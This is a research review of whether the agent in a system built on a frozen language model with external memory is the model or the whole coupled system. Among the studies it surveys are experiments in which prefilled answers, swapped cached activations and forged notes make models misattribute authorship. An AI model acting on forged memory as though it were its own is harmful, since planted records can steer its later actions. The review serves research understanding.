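# Where the agent is when a fixed language model has a memory: the model or the whole system

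## The model, the memory store and the scaffold

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Changing the weights afterwards takes a lot of data and computing power, so companies mostly leave them unchanged once a model is in use. A model whose weights stay fixed is called frozen. It can answer questions or write programs, but its conversations don't alter it.

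Developers now build frozen models into AI agents, systems that work through a task over many steps by editing files, running programs or searching the web. In many of these systems, a program around the model saves text the model has produced as notes and adds them to the model's input hours or weeks later. The notes change how the system behaves, although the model's weights stay the same. The agent, if there is one, could be the model alone or the model together with its notes and the program that handles them.

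van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe the model as a memory-less function: a prompt goes in, an answer comes out, and nothing carries over to the next call. The whole sequence of tokens that the model reads before an output is its context. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation only because a program sends the earlier text along with each new question. That program is the scaffold, which some engineers call a harness. It builds the context, runs whatever tools the output calls for, and reads and writes the memory store, a set of records that sits outside the weights and outlasts the session. Model, store and scaffold together make up the coupled system.

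### One coding agent, two sessions

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that has no memory and so on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Adding a memory store to this assistant shows what the model, the store and the scaffold each do.

Suppose a developer asks it on Friday to repair a program that misreads the dates on some invoices. The scaffold assembles a context from its standing instructions, the request and the relevant source files. The model outputs an edit that upgrades a date-handling library. The scaffold applies the edit and runs the build, which crashes because the payments module works only with the old version. The scaffold adds the error message to the context, and the model outputs a note to correct the parsing function instead of upgrading the date library, because payments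 needs the old version. The scaffold saves the note to a file. When the developer closes the session, the context is lost.

On Monday the developer makes the same request. The scaffold opens a new session, retrieves the note and places it in the context beside the request. This time the model outputs an edit to the parsing function, and the build passes. Nobody has retrained the model since Friday, and the only relevant difference is the file containing the note. Without the note, the context would have been identical to Friday's opening context, and the model would have been exactly as likely to output the upgrade as it was then.

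Commercial systems work much like this. Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each session begins with a fresh context, into which the program loads instructions that people have written and notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions in response to users' corrections and preferences.

### The cycle in symbols

One turn of the cycle takes four lines:

```
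c  = B(x, h, R(M, x))      the scaffold builds the context
y  ~ p_θ(y | c)            the model samples an output
o  = E(y)                  the environment returns an observation
M′ = W(M, y, o)            the write rule produces a new store
```

Here x is the task, h is the history of the session so far, and M is the memory store. R is the retrieval rule, which picks out the records that seem relevant to x, and B is the rule by which the scaffold joins x, h and the retrieved records into a context c. The expression p_θ(y | c) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to output y given c, and ~ means that the system draws y at random according to those probabilities. E is the environment, in this case the repository and the build, and o is what it returns, such as an error message. W is the write rule, which probably leaves M unchanged on most turns. After each turn the scaffold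 also adds y and o to h.

Of the quantities that shape the next output, only θ is fixed by definition. B, R and W usually stay the same throughout a deployment too, but they are ordinary code that a developer can quickly rewrite.

Du gives almost the same cycle, with current goals and a reward signal as further inputs, and stresses that it is a closed loop in which outputs determine what enters the store and the store shapes later outputs. One bad record can therefore spoil many later steps. If Friday's note had named the wrong module as the cause of the problem, Monday's session would have started from that mistake.

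The loop also gives a way to write down the behaviour of the whole system. The Memento-Team (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, describe an agent whose weights never change and which does all its learning through its store. In slightly adapted notation, the probability that the system takes action a in situation s is

```
π(a | s, M) = Σ_r μ(r | s, M) · p_θ(a | s, r)
```

where r runs over the records in the store (plus an empty record, for the occasions when retrieval finds nothing) and μ is the probability of retrieving r. Say the model picks the library upgrade with probability 0.8 without the note and 0.05 with it, and the scaffold retrieves the note nine times in ten. The system then picks the upgrade with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. Better retrieval would push that figure down towards 0.05, again without any change to the model. The Memento-Team add a formal point. The process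 has the Markov property, meaning that its present state is enough to predict what comes next, once the state includes M as well as the situation s.

### What lasts, and in what form

Both h and M hold text from the past, but h is in the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can read at once, and disappears when the session ends. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call the result partial amnesia at the start of every session. Scaffolds can fit a longer conversation into h by replacing older parts with a summary, but summaries can lose important details. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first round of summarizing but is gone by the third. A separate store can keep the original wording.

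In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) cleanly separated the model from its memory store. They gave coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task. Every hour they reset the context and restored the island to its starting state. Only a folder of text files survived, so an assistant had to use that folder to carry anything from one hour to the next.

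Systems also differ in how often they consult the store. In some, an outer layer queries it once at the start of a turn and updates it at the end. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes access at every step of reasoning instead, and reports that recall in a test with a deliberately small window rose from 0 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 4.8. The remaining misses came from the agent's policy for reading the store, not from any loss of stored information.

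The records come in three main kinds, with names borrowed from the psychology of human memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes episodic memory as what happened, semantic memory as what is known, and procedural memory as how to act. In the coding example, a log of Friday's crash would be episodic, the sentence that payments needs the old library would be semantic, and a script that checks every module's requirements before any upgrade would be procedural. Systems often derive semantic and procedural records from episodic ones. In Du's example, three records of a user correcting a date format become one note of the format the user prefers.

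A note that makes a factual claim can be false. One of the island assistants recorded that a rock could not be placed anywhere. Hours later, it tried again from higher up, and the rock stayed where it was put.

Skills are a borderline case of memory. Zhou and colleagues hold that a procedure stops being memory once the system promotes it into explicit reusable guidance, whereas the Memento-Team treat a library of skills as the memory itself. How a skill is stored matters more than whether it is called memory. A skill written as advice affects behaviour only by entering the context and shifting the model's probabilities, while one stored as a program can run from start to finish without the model choosing any of the steps in between.

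### Who decides what goes into the store

A write decision belongs to the model if the sampled output y settles it, and to the scaffold if program code does. Du sorts existing systems into three groups on roughly this basis. In the first, fixed rules manage the memory, such as summarizing every so many turns or deleting records after so many days. In the second, the scaffold offers memory operations to the model as commands, and the model's output determines when they are used. The third group does the same with a model trained specifically to handle those commands. This training changes the weights, but it can finish before deployment, after which the model may be frozen.

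Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers, shows how a system of the second kind can divide even a single decision between the model and the developer's application. The model's output contains a request to view, create, edit or delete a file in a memory directory, and the application may or may not carry it out. The model writes the text of a note, while the application controls where the file is stored, how large it can get and when it expires. If the model requests a new file under a name already in use, the application may overwrite the old file or return an error, and Anthropic accepts either. Anthropic says that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory, and advises developers who want a stronger guarantee to remove such data in code before saving.

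Even the choice to look at the memory store depends on both the model and the software around it. When a developer switches the memory tool on, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to the start of the context to view the memory directory before doing anything else, and to record progress because "Your context window might be reset at any moment". The model produces the request to view the directory, but that request is so likely because of the instruction people wrote.

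Notes also can't enforce a rule the way code can. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model treats its own notes and their written instructions as context, not as enforced configuration. A note against upgrading the library makes the upgrade unlikely, but a hook, which is code that the scaffold runs before it carries out an action, can block the upgrade whatever the model outputs.

*Memento-Skills* mixes the two sources of decisions more thoroughly. After a failed attempt, the system calls a language model to read the record of the attempt and name the skill most responsible, then rewrites that skill's files in a further step. Ordinary code counts each skill's successes and failures. If the success rate has fallen below a threshold, the system either rebuilds the skill around a different approach or writes a new one and adds it to the library. It then tests the changed skill and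 restores the old version if the test fails. It is not obvious who learned from the failure. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same difficulty about simpler systems in which a scaffold prompts a model to criticize its own work. They call it "a matter for debate" whether the model or the scaffold does the self-reflecting.

### Tools, agents and the two positions

Engineers use "tool" for any function that a model can call, such as a file search, and they use "agent" loosely, but this dispute requires narrower definitions. A tool carries out an operation that someone else has chosen, toward a goal that person has set, and leaves the next step to them. An agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, registers their effects, and acts differently later because of them. This definition of an agent follows the textbook one that van Duijn and colleagues give, in which agents act, observe the effects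 and use the feedback to adapt. The definition of a tool is a stipulation, and the line between the two is not sharp. The same textbook gives a welding robot as an example of an agent that is also a tool.

On one view, the agent, if there is one, is the model. The model's output probabilities depend on what the context contains, not on who wrote it, so Monday's edit would have been just as probable if the developer had typed the same note. Having written the note therefore adds nothing to the model's agency.

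On the other view, the agent is the coupled system. That system tried the upgrade, registered the crash, changed its own store and acted differently on Monday, and no single part did all of this.

Much of the engineering literature treats the whole system as the agent, though often for practical reasons. Cloos and colleagues define "agent" as the complete deployed system. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) states that neither the language model alone nor any single memory component is enough for reliable agency over long tasks, which is a claim about what works. Zhou and colleagues go a little further and write that intelligence is no longer in the model alone. They treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and they decline to make any stronger claim about what the agent is.

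Whether the agent is the model or the whole system determines what evaluators test. van Duijn and colleagues reviewed the evidence on five capacities, including language understanding and self-knowledge, and found far more of it for bare models than for models working inside a scaffold. Almost no studies examine internal representations and mechanisms in scaffolded models. The existing evidence is at least about the right object if the agent is the model, but if the agent is the coupled system, most of it concerns only one component, and the whole system can have capacities that the component lacks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once a scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

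Whether the agent is the model or the whole system also affects what regulators and companies classify. The same weights can translate a sentence on request or run for thirty hours with a store of their own notes. A label for the model has to cover both uses, whereas classifying whole systems lets regulators and companies call the first a tool and the second an agent. However, the store keeps changing after they assign the label.

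## Can a fixed model tell who wrote its memory?

The argument for the view that the agent is the model is that Friday's note would have had the same effect on Monday no matter who had written it.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use.
2. With fixed weights, the model's output probabilities depend only on the context.
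3. So two identical contexts produce identical probabilities, whoever wrote the text in them.
4. So a model gains no agency from having written a note that it later reads.
5. So having written the note adds nothing to agency at all, in the model or anywhere else.

The property in step 3 has no established name, but "authorship-blindness" describes it well enough. If A stands for the author of the note, it amounts to

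```
p_θ(y | c, A = model) = p_θ(y | c, A = developer) = p_θ(y | c)
```

because the author is not one of the function's inputs. Two runs can still end differently, since the system draws each output at random, but the odds are the same.

This argument is a reconstruction. The closest published view is that of Perrier and Bennett (2025), who argue in *Position* that agents built on language models remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory, because memory modules never update the model itself: "Memory is just another form of context." Their view supports only steps 1 and 2, though it comes close to step 3.

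Perrier and Bennett, however, conclude that language-model agents are not normal agents. They hold that we can call something an agent only if we can say what belongs to it, follow it through a session, identify it again in a later session, and describe it without contradiction. Language-model agents do badly on all four criteria. Perrier and Bennett don't say that the model is the agent instead. In their view, behaviour that looks like agency appears only in the outputs of the model and its scaffolding, and a system that can't change isn't an agent. A frozen model can't change, so it fails their test more plainly than the coupled system does.

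In one of their examples, two assistants run on the same model with different memory stores, and it is unclear whether they are two agents or one. This is especially awkward for the view that the model is the agent, because every company that runs an assistant on the same weights would then be dealing with the same agent. Counting each running copy of the model as a separate agent would avoid this, but a copy with nothing except its context lasts only as long as the session, so the agent that crashed the build on Friday would no longer exist on Monday.

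Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that the weights are a kind of memory. They accept that weights retain information, but reply that particular memories are hard to locate in the network and that retrieval can be unreliable. Much of their evidence for erratic behaviour comes from studies from 2023 and 2024, so it may not apply well to newer models. Statelessness is more likely to persist in newer models, because it results from freezing the weights and does not depend on how capable the model is.

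### The premise that the last step needs

Step 4 already assumes that agency depends only on how something is disposed to behave now, which not everyone would grant. For example, in the debate over whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind, one proposed condition is that the person endorsed the entry in the past. Under that condition, history matters even when present behaviour is the same.

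Step 5 needs a much stronger assumption, that only the model can be the agent. Without that assumption, step 4 shows only that the model gains nothing from having written the note, and leaves open whether the coupled system gains anything.

Suppose two companies run the same coding assistant with the same model and, on Monday morning, the same note in the store. The system writes its own notes at the first company, and the developer writes them all at the second. The model's probabilities on Monday are the same at both. If Monday's edit then causes a new crash, the first system records the cause and starts Tuesday with a different context, while the second starts with the old note unless the developer changes it. In the notation of the cycle, the two systems had the same θ and M on Monday but different write rules W. Authorship-blindness is a comparison between single calls to the model,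 and W has no effect within a call.

An argument of the same form would apply to people. A person's next action depends on the present state of their brain and surroundings, and not separately on how the brain came to be in that state. If a surgeon could implant an exact copy of a memory, the patient would act on it just as they would have acted on the original. Yet few people would conclude that forming memories adds nothing to human agency. One could reply that a person's memories are inside the person, whereas the note is outside the model. That may well be a relevant difference, but it is a claim about where the agent's boundary lies, and it needs its own defence because the model's inability to tell who wrote its memory doesn't support it.

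### What has to be identical

Step 3 is true by construction, but only for contexts that match in every respect that can affect the model. The tokens must be the same and in the same positions, because a note at the top of a long context can have a different effect from the same note beside the request. The role markers must also match. These are special tokens that show whether text belongs to the user, the model (labelled "Assistant") or a tool.

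If the developer opens the memory file and types Friday's note word for word, Monday's context is the same as if the model had written the note. If the developer types the note into Monday's chat instead, it arrives in a user's turn, and the model may give it more or less weight than it would give the same note in the memory file. Authorship-blindness allows this because the contexts differ.

Scaffolds may put a heading over retrieved notes saying that the model wrote them in an earlier session, but this label is also part of the content. It can change the output probabilities, but it would change them in the same way if the developer had written the notes. Where the text appears can matter more than its label. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge the same action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn, while merely telling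 them that they wrote it has little effect.

The last condition concerns cached activations. As a model reads, it computes internal values called activations for every token at each of its layers. The software caches some of them so that the model can use them when processing later tokens without recomputing them. In ordinary use, the cache adds no new requirement. The weights and the context determine it, so identical contexts produce identical caches, apart from small rounding differences. But researchers can edit the cache directly, and then the same visible text can lead to different outputs.

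### How models read their own writing

Two authors rarely write the same note in the same words, and differences in wording give the model something to respond to. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in how certain a model is about the next token. They measured this by the entropy of the output distribution,

```
H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v
```

where v runs over all the tokens the model could produce and p_v is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and about 0.69 (in units called nats) when it is split evenly between two. Text is on-policy for a model if that model generated it. G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on on-policy text than on other text.

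Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but part of that difference comes from format and subject rather than from who wrote the text. In a fairer test, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and each model then read all five sets of answers in the Assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had simply been more predictable, the other four models should also have had their lowest entropy on them.

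The size of the effect depends on the model's size. In models with around 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text than on text by other models. In models with around 2 billion, the difference was close to zero, and in some cases entropy was slightly higher on the model's own text.

Training matters too. A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from documents that other people wrote. Post-training then teaches it to answer as an assistant. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B read the instruct version's answers at almost the same entropy as those of other models. For OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, G. and Lindsey could test versions saved at successive stages of training:

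| Stage of training | Lower entropy on the model's own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially no |
| After training on example answers | Only when the text stands in the Assistant's turn |
| After training on preferences between answers | Yes, in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no roles marked |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Yes, with a wider gap in all three |

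The first two training stages after the base model used answers that the model had not generated during training. The model apparently doesn't need practice reading its own outputs to respond to them differently. G. and Lindsey find this surprising and don't claim to have a full explanation.

They do have part of a mechanism. The surprise S of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average surprise equals H. G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying likelihood to a fixed context and found that the change in entropy at the next step roughly followed

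```
(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β
```

where H′ is the new entropy. A token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what follows, and a less surprising one makes it more certain. The slope a was similar in the base and instruct models. The constant β was close to zero except when the instruct model was reading text in chat format, where it was strongly negative. In a chat, then, the model becomes more certain even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the model's activations in the directions that represent surprise, entropy rose and fell accordingly.

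This could account for much of the recognition effect. A model's own text contains few tokens to which it assigns low probability, so its entropy falls as it reads. But other texts can also be easy for it to predict. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compares models' own summaries of news articles with summaries by people, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the summaries by people tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own.

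G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation to what they call enaction. A base model predicts what many different characters would write, whereas a post-trained model comes closer to treating the Assistant's words as its own actions, which will shape what it reads next. If they are right, this gives some support to the idea that post-trained models have agent-like features of their own. The entropy results fit this interpretation, but they also fit a simpler explanation that G. and Lindsey raise, which is that post-training makes the model more confident on Assistant text and each unsurprising token adds to that confidence.

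### What models say they wrote

Entropy can show that a model responds to on-policy text even when the model doesn't report it. Asking models whether they wrote a text has given much less consistent results. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to recognize their own text, and that models that were better at this also tended to prefer their own text when judging quality. Davidson and colleagues, using other prompts, found no consistent recognition, because models chose the answer they rated best. Laine and colleagues found that only some models performed above chance.

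Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tried to settle the disagreement by testing ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and every model then judged all of them. In the first task, a model had to say whether it had written the text. Always answering no would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. In the second task, they picked the author from a list of the ten models and were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the longer texts, only four models ever named themselves.

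GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the longer texts but received 97.7% of the guesses, apparently because the guessing models associated good writing with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that it had not been released yet.

These failures don't contradict the entropy results. To name itself as the author, a model has to connect features of a text with a product name, and it may have false beliefs about which products exist. It can have lower entropy on its own text without any such knowledge. Bai and colleagues do show, however, that models can't be relied on to say which notes are theirs.

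*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports much stronger results from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on an easier task. The model was given one-sentence summaries of news articles, about 30 from each source, and asked whether it had written them. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and summaries by people with a probability near zero. But it was about as likely to claim summaries by the base version of the model as its own. G. suggests it took these for something it could have written.

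The model also rejected well-known passages such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it predicts memorized text very easily. Low entropy alone therefore can't explain its answers.

G. then had the same model write summaries as a librarian, a pirate and other characters. With no character assigned, the model claimed to have written the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05, though the same weights had produced both. So it was judging whether the text sounded like the Assistant, the character that post-training gives it by default, rather than whether it had generated the text. When G. also assigned it a character for the judging, it usually claimed the text that best fitted that character.

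What the model recognizes as its own depends on the character described in its instructions. In a deployed system, people write those instructions and the scaffold places them in the context. This makes it hard to use self-recognition to show that the model is the agent.

### Recognizing a style without knowing the author

A model can recognize its own writing and still be blind to authorship, because this kind of recognition uses only the text. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, defines self-recognition this way, as a model's ability to recognize its own traces without contextual memory.

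Suppose that Friday's note is worded in a way that is 20 times as likely to come from the model as from the developer, and that each of them writes half the notes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model wrote it is

```
P(model | note) = (20 × 0.5) / (20 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95
```

A model that made this inference would be right about most notes. But if the developer happened to write exactly the same words, the calculation would still give 0.95 and the inference would be wrong. Similarly, an art expert who attributes paintings by their brushwork would attribute a copy to the original painter if it matched the original in every respect she could examine.

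G. suggests that models implicitly make this kind of comparison. When Llama judges a text while playing a distinctive character, such as a dragon, its answers depend partly on how well that character predicts the text compared with how well the Assistant does. Of 23 possible standards of comparison, the Assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. The evidence is correlational, and G. has not identified the parts of the network that would carry out the comparison.

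Authorship can therefore affect the assistant's behavior even though the model cannot detect it. If the developer takes over note-writing, the wording and content of the notes will probably change, and the assistant may behave differently. Comparisons between human-written and self-written skills measure this kind of difference. Step 3 concerns only the rarer case in which the author changes and the text does not, so it gives no reason to expect that systems will perform equally well whoever writes their notes.

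Even if a model can recognize its own style, a forged note in that style would trigger the same response as a genuine one. So if agency requires a special relation to one's own past actions, the ability to recognize a style doesn't provide that relation.

### What the cache preserves within a session

Within a single session, a model has more evidence than style of who wrote a text, because the cache contains activations from before it wrote its answer. Experiments on whether models use this evidence rely on prefilling, in which someone inserts words into the model's turn as if the model had generated them.

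Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models at Anthropic. A model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next message whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. It could have reached this verdict by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by consulting what it had already computed before the answer.

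To tell these apart, Lindsey added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations on the original sentence. The model then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching word's pattern reduced denials more than adding an unrelated word's pattern. Adding the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against what it had been about to say, as recorded in its earlier activations.

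Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly. Lindsey warns that the abilities described in the paper are unreliable in most of the experiments, that each experiment used only one or a few prompt wordings, and that injected patterns never occur in normal use. Base models did no better than chance on a related test of whether a model can notice that someone has injected a concept. In a follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that this ability comes largely from post-training.

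G. and Lindsey ran a more direct test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model a question, told it that researchers might have written the beginning of its answer, and had it judge after answering whether they had done so. Some questions were open, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Others named the subject, such as haggis. Post-trained models tend to settle on a subject for an open question before producing the first token, so the cached activations for the question may already encode the intended subject.

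The researchers swapped those cached activations and left the text unchanged. In one version, the model answered an open question freely, and the researchers then replaced the cached activations for that question with those from a question about a specific subject. The model then reported that someone had prefilled its answer, although nobody had. In each of the eight subject areas they tried, at least one timing of the swap produced this error.

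In the other version, they prefilled the answer to an open question with text about a specific subject. In the five areas where the model reliably detected short prefills, it assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that its answer had been prefilled. When they swapped in the activations from the matching specific question, this probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

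The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to start its analysis, so the model seems to compare the answer with the intended subject only when it has to give a verdict. G. and Lindsey also split the swap's effect into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the remaining part changed it as much as the whole swap did. The explicit reports therefore rely on a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy on a model's own text, which may be why a model can show the entropy effect and still give poor answers about authorship.

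Because of these experiments, the conditions for authorship-blindness include cached activations. The model gave different verdicts on the same text because the cache was different. But the verdicts did not track who had written the words. The researchers got the model to disown an answer it had generated and to accept an opening they had inserted. The verdicts depended on whether the answer fitted a stored intention, and that intention can be forged too.

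A memory store made of text files doesn't preserve even this. On Friday the scaffold saved only the words of the note, and on Monday the model computes new activations from them. The activations that came before the note, including any trace of what the model was about to write, were lost when Friday's session ended. On Monday the model therefore can't check the note against Friday's intention, and has only the note's text, its position in the context and any label to go on. A scaffold could in principle save the cache along with the note, but the model would respond the same way to a perfect copy that someone else had put there.

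It is still uncertain how strongly models respond to their own notes in working systems. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models can partly tell when someone else has supplied or altered their earlier turns, though this ability varies a great deal between settings. G. and Lindsey did not test contexts like the coding assistant's, where a few lines by the model are mixed with source files, error messages and instructions from other authors, and they say they don't know how the entropy effect behaves there.

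## How behaviour changes when memory changes and the weights do not

In the policy formula from *Memento-Skills*, a system's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions) depends on its memory store M as well as its weights θ. A system that keeps rewriting its store can therefore keep changing its policy while θ stays fixed. Experiments can measure how large these changes are and whether they make a system less safe as well as more capable.

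### Read, act, receive feedback, write

The system in *Memento-Skills* starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and running terminal commands. It handles each new task in four steps:

1. **Read.** A router, which is a small separate model, picks the skill most likely to help. If no skill fits, the system can write a new one on the spot.
2. **Act.** The frozen model, Gemini-3.1-Flash in the experiments, reads the task, the chosen skill and a list of general tips saved after earlier failures. It then carries out the task.
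3. **Receive feedback.** A judge compares the result with a reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect.
4. **Write.** The system updates the skill's success rate. After a failure it also saves a new tip, revises or replaces a skill, and tries the task again, up to a fixed number of times.

If a skill for reading tables fails on a table with merged cells, the system might add an instruction to the skill to check for merged cells first. The next time the router picks that skill, the model reads the new instruction and is more likely to check. In the same way, the coding assistant was more likely to leave the date library alone on Monday.

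The third step is the hardest to reproduce outside a benchmark because it needs a reference answer. A coding assistant gets a comparable signal when a build passes or crashes. Many other tasks have no such check, and a system that learns from incorrect judgments will save bad advice.

*Memento-Skills* also gives a mathematical reason to expect improvement from a growing store. An earlier paper from the same line of work bounds how far the system can fall short of the best possible policy:

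```
sup_s |V*(s) − V_M(s)| ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · (ε(r_M) + δ_M)
```

V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s under the best policy, and V_M(s) is the expected total reward for the system with store M. R_max is the largest reward possible in one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The radius r_M measures how far a new task can lie from the nearest stored skill, ε(r_M) is the model's error when it applies a skill to a task that far away, and δ_M is the error from retrieving the wrong skill. Adding skills shrinks r_M, which reduces the model's error without changing the model. The bound is too loose to predict scores, since the factor in front is 200 times R_max when γ is 0.9, but it separates the model's contribution from those of the store and the router.

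### How much the system gained

The Memento-Team tested the system on two sets of questions. GAIA contains practical questions that take several steps and often need web searches or files. The team used 100 of them for training and 65 for testing. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains questions written by experts, and the team used 788 for training and 342 for testing, across eight academic subjects. The baseline used the same model and kept the retrieval and feedback steps but never revised or added a skill.

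| Questions answered correctly | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Training, first attempt | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Training, last round | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| Test, baseline | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |

The rise in scores during training overstates what the system learned, because the system was retrying questions that a judge had already marked wrong. The test questions were new. On HLE, the full system more than doubled the baseline's score. On GAIA, it gained 13.7 points, or about nine questions out of 65, but its test score was hardly higher than its score on first attempts at the training questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a case study in the paper also suggests that little of the GAIA training carried over to the test. The system never used most of its revised GAIA skills in the test, because no test question was similar enough.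 HLE questions in the same subject have more in common, so after revising a skill on one biology question, the system often used it again on another.

By the end of training, the store had grown from five skills to 41 for GAIA and 235 for HLE. Rewriting the store can change what a system with a frozen model can do, but the benefit depends on whether future tasks resemble past ones.

### Curated and self-generated skills

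Comparing the system with its baseline shows what the whole writing process adds. Other experiments swap the skills, the scaffold or the model and keep the rest fixed.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on the same 87 tasks, with and without skills curated by experts. The tasks came from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and the natural sciences, and automatic tests decided whether a system passed. The skills contained general procedures, not answers, and the task instructions never mentioned them, so each system had to find the relevant skill itself.

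Skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, but skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks.

The researchers also had three of the combinations write their own skills for a task and then solve it with only those skills. Scores were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Curated skills had raised the scores of these three combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

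The experiment can't show that models make poor use of their own writing, because the curated and self-generated skills contained different text. Li and colleagues read the records of the runs and found three causes for the fall in scores. Sometimes the system never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took the place of work on the task, and sometimes the skills were confidently wrong. None of these causes involves a model treating a text differently because it wrote it. Given authorship-blindness, scores from identical skills in identical contexts would differ only by random variation.

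The systems in *SkillsBench* also wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no failures to learn from. Friday's note, by contrast, came after the build had crashed, and the skills in *Memento-Skills* change after a judge has marked an answer wrong. The fall in *SkillsBench* is therefore evidence about writing advice in advance, and only weak evidence about writing it from experience.

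The size of the drop from self-generated skills probably also depends on the set-up. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points, almost the same as now, but self-generated skills lowered them by only 1.3.

Curated skills also make the context longer, and Li and colleagues did not compare them with irrelevant text of the same length. Length alone seems unlikely to explain the gains, though, because tasks with compact skills improved by 19.0 points and tasks with the most comprehensive skills by only 0.7.

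### The same model in two scaffolds

Three of the models in *SkillsBench* ran both in their developer's own scaffold and in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that works with many models.

| Model | Scaffold | No skills | Curated skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
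| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |

Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0 in one scaffold and 42.1 in the other, a difference of 0.9 points. With skills, it scored 61.2 and 53.1, a difference of 8.1 points. The weights and skill files were the same in both scaffolds, so about 7 points of the second difference come from how the scaffold and the skills work together, which statisticians call an interaction. Because of this interaction, the system's score is not a sum of separate contributions from the model, the skills and the scaffold.

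With GPT-5.5, by contrast, OpenHands led by 4.7 points without skills and by 0.8 with them. All three models gained more from skills in their developer's own scaffold, perhaps because the developer had designed or trained the model and scaffold to work together, though three cases are too few to be sure.

The choice of model still made a larger difference overall. The fifteen models run in OpenHands, which included small, cheap ones as well as large ones, scored from 20.1% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 67.3% (GPT-5.5) with skills. But six of the stronger models scored between 52.8% and 58.4% in OpenHands, a spread of 5.6 points, while Opus 4.7's score differed by 8.1 points between the two scaffolds. The choice of scaffold could therefore easily change which of these six appears most capable.

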